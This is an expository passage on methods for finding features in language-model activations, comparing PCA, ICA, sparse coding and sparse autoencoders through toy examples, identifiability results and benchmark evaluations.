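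We can estimate how closely those axes align with the features. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between an arbitrary axis and a random direction is typically about 0.1 in absolute value. Among 3,200 such directions, the largest is about 0.36. The first principal component has a slightly higher cosine with its closest feature, a little over 0.4, because it points where the features are a bit more concentrated. At that cosine, only 16% of the component's squared length lies along the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used a cosine of 0.8 as the threshold for counting a feature as recovered.

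At larger widths, the closest match is worse. In 768 dimensions, an arbitrary axis has a cosine of about 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 random directions. A typical feature in the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is at least that close to its nearest neighbour.

### Why rare features barely affect the components

If a feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its direction has length one, it adds p(1 − p) to the total variance of the activations. A feature active on 10% of tokens contributes 0.09, and one active on one token in 100,000 contributes 0.00001. To contribute as much as the common feature, the rare one would need a value of about 95 when active.

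Language models probably have features with very different frequencies, so synthetic benchmarks include this variation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign their features base probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and the more common features also tend to have larger values. The most common feature has several hundred times as much variance as the rarest.

The second version of the data by Korznikov and colleagues is more extreme, with activation probabilities from about 6% down to about three in a million. If we treat every active value as 1, the rarest half of the 3,200 features together account for less than 1% of the variance, so they have almost no influence on the components' directions.

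PCA also doesn't neatly recover the common features in this dataset. The most frequent feature has a variance of about 0.06, while all the features together produce a variance of about 0.2 along an average direction. The 100 most frequent features contribute only about 27% of the total variance. So even the leading components mostly combine many features, because no single feature has enough variance to dominate one.

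It might still be reasonable to rank directions by variance if a model tended to use high-variance directions more. Whether it does depends on the layers that follow. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes to an activation vector change the vector at the final layer. For changes small enough that this linear description holds, the mean squared effect of the variation along a unit vector u is

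(variance along u) × ‖Ju‖².

PCA ranks directions only by their variance. Later layers can amplify a direction with little variance or ignore one with a lot, so variance doesn't determine how large an effect a direction has.

### High variance with little effect

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a direction of the second kind in GPT-2 Small. They took the first principal component of the activations before layer 10 and, for every token except the first in each text, replaced the value along it with a value from another text. The KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions, which is zero when the two are identical, was only 0.01, the smallest for any of the first 30 components.

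The component has large variance because activations at the first position in a text are extreme outliers, and the component points almost exactly in their direction. Tokens that mark the end of a text are smaller outliers along the same line. The experiment shows that PCA ranked first a direction along which the activation's exact value hardly matters at almost every position. It left the first position unchanged, so it doesn't show that the direction is unimportant there.

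Any method that minimises squared error has this problem. Braun and colleagues also trained two sparse autoencoders, a form of sparse dictionary learning. One had to reconstruct the activations at this layer, and the other had to preserve the model's output and later activations. They then mapped the dictionary directions from both autoencoders together. One region of the map, made up of directions pointing partly away from the first principal component, contained 593 directions from the first autoencoder and two from the second. The first autoencoder, which minimised squared error, had used hundreds of directions to represent variation that the model mostly ignores.

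### Low variance with a large effect

The opposite case is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens gives a direction that measures how strongly a small change to the activation vector would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts.

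They then tested how much of a concept's representation the model needs in order to report the concept. They recorded activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

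In the main experiment, the model picked an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Before it answered, the researchers swapped the representation of that item for that of another, such as soccer for rugby. Swapping only the lens parts of the representations put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5%, although they held about 93% of the variance. Swaps along the pure lens directions succeeded in 88%.

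This result shows that effect need not follow variance, but it does not test PCA directly. The 6–7% is a share of one concept's vector, not the variance of a principal component. The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size, so the experiment compares equal steps in different directions rather than the two parts at their natural sizes. They built the lens from effects on output tokens, so we would expect it to do well at changing which word the model outputs. The remainder matters for other things, since the model could still write fluently when they suppressed the lens part.

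*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) suggests why such a small part can have a large effect. Ostrow shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, consistently across contexts and token positions. In the formula above, these directions have a large ‖Ju‖². Ostrow confirmed the predicted preferences in a small transformer and in a statistical model with known features.

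One possible remedy is to include the second factor in the ranking. Hänni and colleagues describe a method by Graziani and colleagues that does this for an image network by multiplying each singular value by the output's average sensitivity to the corresponding direction. This could move the first component of GPT-2 Small far down the list. But it only reorders the directions that SVD already chose, so a component that mixes several features still mixes them.

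### When SVD does find the features

SVD reliably recovers feature directions when a model has at most d features, their directions are nearly orthogonal, their values are uncorrelated, and their variances are clearly different. The difference in variances matters most when the directions overlap slightly. The table shows what PCA returns for two independent features whose directions have a dot product of 0.1.

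| Variance of feature 1 ÷ variance of feature 2 | Cosine of component 1 with feature 1 | Cosine of component 2 with feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.99 |

If the two features have equal variance, even this small overlap makes PCA return one component along the average of their directions and another along the difference. If one feature has twice the variance of the other, PCA finds both directions almost exactly.

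PCA can identify orthogonal features only if their variances differ. When every feature was active, the toy model by Elhage and colleagues stored two features at right angles. These features had the same variance and vectors of about the same length, so the activations varied about equally in every direction. PCA cannot identify the two features from these activations, even though the model is not using superposition.

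Correlations cause a similar problem. If two features with orthogonal directions and equal variances tend to occur together, the components are again their sum and their difference. Sometimes, though, the model itself stores the sum, as in the toy models that merged features because they had too few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that merging also depends on how often the features are active. With three pairs of features that were rarely active, but always active together within a pair, the model stored all six in a hexagon, with partners next to each other. When the pairs were active more often, partners gradually merged into a single direction, until the solution was equivalent to PCA. A component that combines merged partners describes the model correctly, because the model does not represent them separately.

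Narrow datasets can make the conditions easier to meet, because they may involve few features with little overlap. A dataset built around one contrast can also give that contrast much more variance than anything else, which helps explain why leading components are sometimes useful. But researchers usually can't check all the conditions, because they don't know the feature directions in advance. They can check whether the components have clearly different variances, but that isn't enough, because the components of a pentagon also have clearly different variances when two neighbouring features are more active than the rest.

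## How sparse dictionary learning finds more directions than dimensions

PCA finds a definite set of directions by assuming that they are orthogonal. Sparse dictionary learning instead assumes that each activation vector is a sum of only a few directions from a dictionary, which may contain many more directions than the vector has dimensions. These directions need not be orthogonal, and different inputs can use different ones.

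### Sparse coding

The method comes from research on vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for patterns that could rebuild patches of natural images, using only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns they found resembled those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 1997 they published a study of overcomplete dictionaries, which have more patterns than a patch has dimensions.

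For a dictionary of m directions, sparse coding minimises the following quantity, summed over all recorded activations:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, each of length one. The list z holds the coefficients for one activation, and the researcher chooses λ, which sets how strongly they are penalized. The first term measures the error in reconstructing h as the weighted sum Dz. Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients would be more direct, but no known method solves that problem quickly in every case. Penalizing their absolute values also pushes most of them to zero, and the resulting problem is much easier to solve.

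*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes the usual algorithm, which alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for every activation, which is basis pursuit with some reconstruction error allowed. It then holds the coefficients fixed and improves the dictionary.

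### Why sparsity finds the pentagon

PCA could not find the pentagon's five features because the variance was the same in every direction. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 on any pair of orthogonal axes. Sparse coding instead uses the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which depends on the choice of axes.

Suppose one feature is active with a value of 1 and we have two dictionaries. One contains the five true directions. The other contains two orthogonal axes, the first aligned with the feature at 0 degrees.

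| Active feature | Summed coefficients, two axes | Summed coefficients, true directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 72° or 288° | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 144° or 216° | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Average of all five | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Rotating the axes does not help, because the average penalty stays between 1.26 and 1.28. Five directions are not enough either. A pentagon rotated 18 degrees from the true one also reconstructs every activation exactly, but its penalty is 1.05.

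In this example, no other set of directions can rebuild the inputs with as small a sum of absolute weights as the true ones. A weighted sum of unit vectors is never longer than the sum of the absolute weights, so the absolute weights needed to rebuild a vector of length one must add up to at least 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if every direction used lies along that vector. A dictionary must therefore contain all five feature directions, up to sign, to reach a sum of 1 on each of the five inputs. The same argument works for any number of features and dimensions, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

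Sparse coding can fail when two features are active. If the features at 0 and 144 degrees both have a value of 1, their sum has length 0.62 and points along 72 degrees, exactly where a third feature lies. Sparse coding then gives the third feature a value of 0.62, because one small coefficient has a lower sparsity penalty than two large ones. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, inputs with one active feature are more than nine times as common as inputs with two, so these errors are too rare to much affect the directions the method learns.

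### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every activation, which is slow when there are billions of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a fixed formula for the coefficients instead. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the formula for latent i is

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − c) + bᵢ),

and the reconstruction is

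ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each latent has a reading vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a dictionary direction dᵢ. The vector c is a learned offset, similar to the average that PCA subtracts. The part that computes the latents is the encoder, and the part that adds up the directions is the decoder. The loss for one activation is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The latents cannot be negative, so this is the same loss as in sparse coding. Two features that point in opposite directions need two latents.

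Training works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Take a batch of these activations and compute the latents, the reconstructions and the loss.
3. Adjust the reading vectors, directions, biases and offset slightly to reduce the loss.
4. Rescale every dictionary direction to length one. Without this step, the autoencoder could halve all its latents and double its directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.
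5. Every so often, find the latents that have stopped activating and reset their reading vectors to match activations that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.
6. Repeat from step 2 with new batches.

Training doesn't use labels, and in this version it doesn't use the language model's outputs either. Researchers can therefore check the directions separately by measuring how they affect those outputs.

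In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same vector for reading and writing, so eᵢ and dᵢ always point the same way. They expected the directions that detect and represent a feature to be very similar, and sharing the vector also halves the memory. But when features overlap, a different reading vector can be more accurate, as in the example of cats and happiness. Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some loss on neurons.

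### From artificial data to GPT-4

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data in 2022. They generated activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active at a time. The autoencoder recovered almost all the directions, even with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary. The sparsity penalty had to fall within a range spanning about a factor of ten. The results on a small language model were much less clear. When the researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes, the average cosine similarity between each direction and its closest match never exceeded about 0.4.

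Bricken and colleagues first considered removing superposition from the language model itself. They trained models with very sparse neurons, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to several features. This can happen even in a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, trained on text that always has one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must split its probability among the other three tokens whenever the neuron is silent, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the neuron that mixes features.

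"Towards Monosemanticity" applied dictionary learning to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to both academic citations and Korean text. Its sparse autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion activations. The paper examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. Standard dictionary learning methods had overfitted, and the paper found that training the autoencoder on more data made its latents easier to interpret.

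Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They had to change the original design to do this.

### What a one-step encoder misses

The encoder computes one dot product per latent, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Bricken and colleagues kept it this simple because it is fast enough for billions of activations and resembles a transformer's own feed-forward block. The resemblance matters because a full sparse solver might recover features that the transformer itself cannot extract from the activations.

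The disadvantage is that this encoder cannot always find the right coefficients, even when they can be recovered. O'Neill and colleagues proved this for inputs with two or more active features. The argument uses the readings before the ReLU:

1. If feature j is active alone, every other latent must be zero, so its reading must be zero or negative.
2. If features i and j are both active, the reading of latent i is the sum of what each feature contributes. It must equal the value of feature i, so feature j must contribute exactly zero.
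3. This holds for every pair, so the n × n table of contributions has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and has rank n.
4. The readings are dot products in d dimensions, so the rank is at most d. If n is greater than d, this is a contradiction.

For example, when at most two of the three features at 120 degrees are active, subtracting the smallest of the three dot products from each and multiplying by 2/3 recovers the features' values exactly. No encoder made of reading vectors and biases followed by a ReLU can do this for every input. O'Neill and colleagues' result shows only that such an encoder cannot be exact on all inputs, and does not rule out one that is accurate on most.

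In a test on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, sparse coding did over 10% better than an autoencoder at predicting the feature values and about 10% better at finding the directions. One compromise is to train an autoencoder, keep its dictionary, and then use a sparse solver to find the coefficients. When given the true dictionary, the solver produced the most accurate feature values of the methods tested.

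*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats sparse autoencoders as a fast approximation to sparse coding that matches its results only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 directions on GPT-2 Small. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder lowered the reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055, while the average number of active latents fell from 36 to 31. The latents also became easier to describe. An AI model wrote a description of each latent, and a second copy used the description to predict which tokens would activate the latent. The median F1 score of these predictions rose from about 0.6 to 0.83. The iterative solver had a higher error of 0.070, although they had not optimised it for this scale.

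These results suggest that a more powerful encoder does not have to make latents harder to interpret. They don't show that the transformer can read those latents, because a latent may be easy to describe without being a property that later layers use. O'Neill and colleagues argue that one step is too strict a limit, since activations are the product of many layers of computation. Later layers can also apply several steps to what they read.

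### Repairing the original design

The penalty on the latents makes their values too small. Suppose that a feature has value t and nothing interferes with it. Its latent then minimises (t − z)² + λz, which gives

z = t − λ/2.

With λ at 0.2, the value of every active latent is 0.1 too low, and features with values below 0.1 disappear. Lowering λ reduces this shrinkage but also weakens the pressure to use few latents.

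In the pentagon, the ReLU encoder needs a negative bias to cancel the dot product of 0.31 between neighbours. As in the toy model, that bias also lowers the correct latent's value. The table shows this value when one feature is active, for four encoders that use the true directions as reading vectors.

| Encoder | Feature value 1 | Feature value 0.5 | Feature value 0.2 | Neighbours turn on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
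| ReLU without a bias | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.32 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0 | No |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.32 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| TopK, keeping one latent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |

TopK, which Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, keeps the K largest readings for each activation and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly, so training no longer needs the penalty that caused shrinkage. But every token gets the same number of latents. In the pentagon, keeping one latent loses a feature whenever two are active, and keeping two turns on a neighbouring latent whenever only one feature is active. A later version, BatchTopK, fixes the average number across a batch and lets individual tokens use more or fewer.

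Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead latents, which never activate and so waste space in the dictionary. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of latents died. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's reading vector to point in its dictionary direction, and added a second loss that trains dead latents to model the error left by the active ones. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents for GPT-4 were dead.

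*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU for autoencoders. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets inputs below it to zero, and leaves inputs above it unchanged. The loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, regardless of its value, so the penalty gives no incentive to shrink the values.

The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually has no effect on a single activation, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Averaged over many activations, however, the loss changes smoothly, because raising a threshold turns a latent off slightly more often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated this change from the readings that fell within a narrow window around the threshold. Training balances the reduction in the penalty from turning a latent off for one more activation against the added reconstruction error.

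At equal sparsity on Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK. Both methods produced some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption, a fault that a better threshold cannot fix. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" along orthogonal directions, each with a value of 1. On the word "short", two separate latents have coefficients that sum to 2, while a single latent along the combined direction has a coefficient of 1.41, so a penalty on summed coefficients favors the single latent. The combined latent also takes up one of the K places in a TopK autoencoder instead of two. Because "short" always starts with S, the combined latent is correct whenever the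 word appears. But the latent for "starts with S" no longer activates on "short", even though the feature is present.

Shi and colleagues describe Bussmann and colleagues' response to absorption, a Matryoshka autoencoder that divides its dictionary into nested parts. Each part has to rebuild the activation on its own, so the smallest part must represent "starts with S" without help from the latent for "short", which belongs to a larger part. In a test on first letters, this greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. However, the researchers impose the nesting, and it gave no clear advantage on board-game models with known features.

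### When the answer is unique

Recovering the features requires a unique solution to two problems: finding the coefficients when the dictionary is known, and finding the dictionary itself.

For a known dictionary, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition based on the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent (one of them is a weighted sum of the others). If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most k directions. Subtracting one description from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equal to zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent and the spark would be at most 2k.

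The pentagon has a spark of 3, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The condition therefore guarantees a unique answer only when one feature is active, which is consistent with the error at 0 and 144 degrees. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, so descriptions with up to 384 active features are unique. But a unique description can still be very hard to find, and small errors in the activation can make different descriptions almost equally good. If two latents have the same direction, the spark is 2, and even one active feature has several descriptions.

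Practical recovery therefore requires stronger conditions, such as small overlaps between all pairs of directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether trained autoencoders' dictionaries meet these conditions. It adds that the existing guarantees apply to exact sparse coding solutions, which the usual encoder is probably too simple to reach.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived an exact solution for a simplified sparse autoencoder that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same vectors for reading and writing. The features are independent, and their directions form opposite pairs or polygons. In this setting, the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the latents often have the wrong values.

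In one example, the second and third features point in opposite directions, and the three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. In another, three features 120 degrees apart have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

In work presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Cui and colleagues concluded that standard sparse autoencoders fail unless the true features are extremely sparse. Some of this failure is unavoidable. When opposite features have values of 1.0 and 0.8, the activation contains only their difference, so no method could recover both values. The second example has the same activation as values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A better readout would recover that sparser input exactly, but the autoencoder misses its second feature completely.

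Recovery provably succeeds in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. In that limit, if the number of latents equals the number of features, the true directions are the only solution, apart from their order. Extreme sparsity in this sense is a stricter condition than each feature being rare. If an average of 20 out of 16,384 features are active per input, the average feature is absent from about 99.9% of inputs, but almost every input has many active features.

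The recovery proof also requires every pair of feature directions to have a dot product of zero or less. At most 2d directions can satisfy this in d dimensions, so at width 768 the guarantee covers no more than 1,536 features. It doesn't cover the pentagon, because neighbouring directions there have a positive dot product. Cui and colleagues went beyond the 2d limit in experiments with 200 features in 20 dimensions, and found that fewer features activated each latent on average as the features became sparser. This is evidence that sparsity matters in general, but it does not extend the proof.

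Other guarantees make different assumptions. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Tang and colleagues studied an approximate loss that is valid for sufficiently sparse features, and showed that only the true features minimise it. Shi and colleagues also describe a modified autoencoder whose guarantee assumes a particular model of how the activations arise. To apply any of these results to a transformer, researchers would have to show that its activations meet the assumptions, or that the result still holds when they don't.

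### Rebuilding activations without finding features

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its directions have nothing to do with the features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a direction for every possible activation. In a plane, 360 directions spaced one degree apart are enough to put one within half a degree of any activation. A single latent can then rebuild the activation with an error below 1% of its length, whether or not the data have any features.

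Even with the correct dictionary, the latents can contain mistakes that don't affect the reconstruction error. If W contains the true directions and r is the list of errors in the feature values, the squared reconstruction error is ‖Wr‖², so any r for which Wr is zero has no effect on it. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, there are at least 15,616 linearly independent errors like this. Sparsity rules out many of these mistakes because they would require too many active latents.

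How well the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour depends heavily on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder. On a common scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%, the autoencoder scored 98.2%. But GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The first result looks better because it compares the reconstruction's damage with the much greater damage from setting the activations to zero. Neither figure measures what fraction of the latents are features.

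### Why dictionary size is not a feature count

The researcher chooses the number of latents before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same 512 neurons of one language model, and the largest had 256 times as many latents as the smallest.

Training does not correct a dictionary that has more latents than there are features. In the pentagon, when two neighbouring features both have a value of 1, their sum has length 1.62 and points halfway between them. Because latents cannot be negative, representing this sum with the true directions gives a sparsity penalty of 2. A sixth latent along the sum would reduce the penalty to 1.62, so adding it lowers the loss even though there are only five features.

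Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error declined smoothly as the dictionary grew, with a floor that extra latents did not remove. There was no clear change at a particular dictionary size that might have revealed the number of features. That number could still be finite, since we would also expect a smooth decline if larger dictionaries gradually captured rarer features. The floor could come from noise or from structure that sparse directions cannot describe.

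Counting only the latents that activate does not solve the problem either. Another autoencoder, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were live. But Gao and colleagues' work on dead latents showed that the share of live latents depends on the training method. Live latents can also duplicate one another. Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues note that its release included a warning that many of its latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

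## Linear baselines and sparse dictionaries compared on language models

With artificial data, we can compare the directions a method returns with the true features. A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers compare methods by testing how well people or other models can describe a direction, and how well a few directions can detect or change a known property.

### Describing what activates a direction

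Cunningham and colleagues ran an early comparison on Pythia-70M, a small language model of width 512. They trained autoencoders with 1,024 latents on its residual stream and scored 150 directions from each method by automated interpretability, a procedure developed at OpenAI:

1. Find the text fragments on which the direction is most active, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask for a description of what activates it.
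2. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the direction's activation on each token of ten other fragments. Five of these activate the direction strongly and five are random.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the score, and a perfect description would get 1.

The first five latents for layer 1 had scores from −0.11 to 0.57. One with a score of 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it.

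In the early layers, the autoencoder's latents scored far higher on average than principal components, random directions or single coordinates. ICA, the best of the alternatives, roughly matched the autoencoder at layer 4, and in the final layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that autoencoders may work less well in later layers. Another possibility is that later directions are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

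A principal component is active on nearly every input, while a latent is usually zero, which might have favoured the latents. To check, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the few strongest principal or independent components for each input. The difference in sparsity explained only a small part of the gap.

Dictionaries with half as many directions as the activation vector has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so having more directions than dimensions does not explain the higher scores. The scores support the claim that PCA chooses the wrong directions, but they are not evidence that it returns too few. The variance of a latent's activations had almost no correlation with its score (0.02). Skew and kurtosis, which are higher for rarely active latents, had weak correlations of 0.20 and 0.15.

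*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models with a simpler test. A judge model reads a description of a latent and predicts which of 14 passages activate it, and the score is the judge's accuracy. Latents from the Gemma Scope autoencoders scored well above feed-forward neurons, principal components and residual-stream coordinates. Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA on 200 million activations, so a shortage of data does not explain its low score. But almost every principal component has a nonzero value on every token, which puts PCA at a disadvantage in a test based on predicting when a direction is active.

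Autoencoders trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights scored only slightly lower than autoencoders trained on the trained model, and both scored far above residual-stream coordinates. A network with random weights has not learned any features from text, so a high score shows that people can describe when a latent is active, but not that the latent matches something the model learned.

### Changing the model's answer

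Interventions test whether the model uses a direction. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, then patched the first run by replacing its values along a chosen set of directions with those from the second run. They used the KL divergence between the patched predictions and those of the second run to measure how much of the change the patch carried over.

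At layer 11, the autoencoder needed fewer patched directions than PCA to reach the same divergence, and it changed the activations less. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA. A search algorithm ordered the directions separately for each method, so PCA did not have to use its components in order of variance.

PCA does better if the goal is to carry over the whole change. Patching all its components replaces the activation exactly and brings the divergence to zero, while an autoencoder's reconstruction error limits how close to zero it can get. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

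A good intervention should also leave unrelated facts unchanged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested this on Llama 2 7B with cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a method's directions for continents, they ran the model on a prompt about Paris and replaced the values along those directions with the values for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same.

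PCA and the autoencoder learned their directions without labels, but Huang and colleagues then used a classifier trained on labels to select the relevant directions. The table gives scores in percent for each method's best layer.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Autoencoder with 16,384 latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
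| Supervised probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Best method trained on interventions | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Selecting principal components did no better than replacing the whole vector, and the autoencoder beat PCA by eight or nine points. But an intervention that did nothing would score about 50, because it would never change the chosen attribute and would always preserve the others. A method can therefore gain points just by changing less. The best method had a large advantage because it learned a subspace from labelled examples of the same changes it was tested on.

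### Detecting a property with a few directions

Sparse probing tests whether a method concentrates a known property in a few directions. For a property such as "this text is in French", researchers find the k directions whose average activations differ most between texts with and without it. They then train a linear classifier on those k activations alone and measure its accuracy on new texts.

SAEBench has 35 such tasks, covering languages, professions, product reviews, programming languages and news topics. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the residual-stream coordinates had an accuracy of 0.65, and every autoencoder did significantly better. The autoencoders' lead over PCA grew substantially as k rose from one to five.

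Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested one Gemma Scope autoencoder at this layer, with about 65,000 latents, and measured an accuracy of 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five. So a single latent was often not enough to detect a named property. This may be because a property such as "is a dentist" corresponds to several features of the model, or because the autoencoder split one feature into several latents, but the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

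The test can distinguish between methods only if the number of directions is small. A classifier with access to all the principal components can match any linear classifier on the original activations, because the components only rotate the coordinates.

### What ICA adds to the covariance

PCA is a weak representative of linear methods because it uses only the covariance matrix. ICA also returns at most d directions but uses more of the information in the data.

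ICA first whitens the activations by centring them and rescaling them along the principal components so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Any further rotation leaves the covariance unchanged, so covariance can't determine which rotation to use. ICA instead chooses the rotation that makes the distributions of the individual coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible.

This works because mixtures of independent features look more Gaussian than the features themselves. The earlier feature that was active on 1% of inputs had a kurtosis of 180, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. An equal mixture of two such features has a kurtosis of only 91.5. If the cat and happiness features in the model of width two were independent and sparse, ICA could therefore recover their separate directions even though they overlap, whereas PCA returned mixtures of them.

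Describing d feature directions takes d² numbers. The covariance matrix determines only d(d + 1)/2 of them, and the choice of rotation determines the remaining d(d − 1)/2. ICA also chooses the rotation, so it can identify a full set of d overlapping directions.

ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, which gives it a much clearer signal than a search for high variance, even when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose that 16,384 independent, equally common features have random directions in 768 dimensions, and that an average of 20 are active at a time, each with a value of 1. The variance is only about 5% higher along a feature direction than along an arbitrary one, but the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3, its value for a Gaussian) is about 1.8 along a feature direction and 0.15 along an arbitrary one.

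ICA still cannot list all these features, since it returns at most 768 directions. Those directions must be orthogonal in the whitened data, so ICA accumulates errors from forcing directions apart, as PCA does. Some arrangements cause other failures. For example, ICA that maximises kurtosis cannot find the five features in the pentagon when they are independent and equally active, because kurtosis is then the same in every direction of the plane.

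### A better test of ICA

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that earlier comparisons underestimated ICA. Cunningham and colleagues had used scikit-learn's standard implementation, which Liu and Han consider unreliable on language-model activations. When they ran the standard algorithm on a million activations from GPT-2 Small, it met its own convergence criterion in only two of the 12 layers. Tokens with extremely large activations slowed it down, and a few components that never settled could keep a whole layer from meeting the criterion.

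Liu and Han rescaled every activation vector to length one before fitting ICA, and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged. These two changes raised the number of accepted layers from two to ten, although two of the ten passed only because of the looser criterion. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. They worked with GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, so their results don't show how much better ICA would have done on Pythia with these changes.

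Human annotators then examined 50 randomly chosen components from each model. They proposed a label for each component and tested it on new sentences. For example, a component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but 0.16 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. The annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested those 127 labels on further sentences and judged 121 supported and six partly supported.

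These results show that most ICA components respond to something people can recognise. The audit covered only ICA, so it does not show how ICA compares with other methods. It also included only components that converged, and examined each one only for the sign with the strongest activation.

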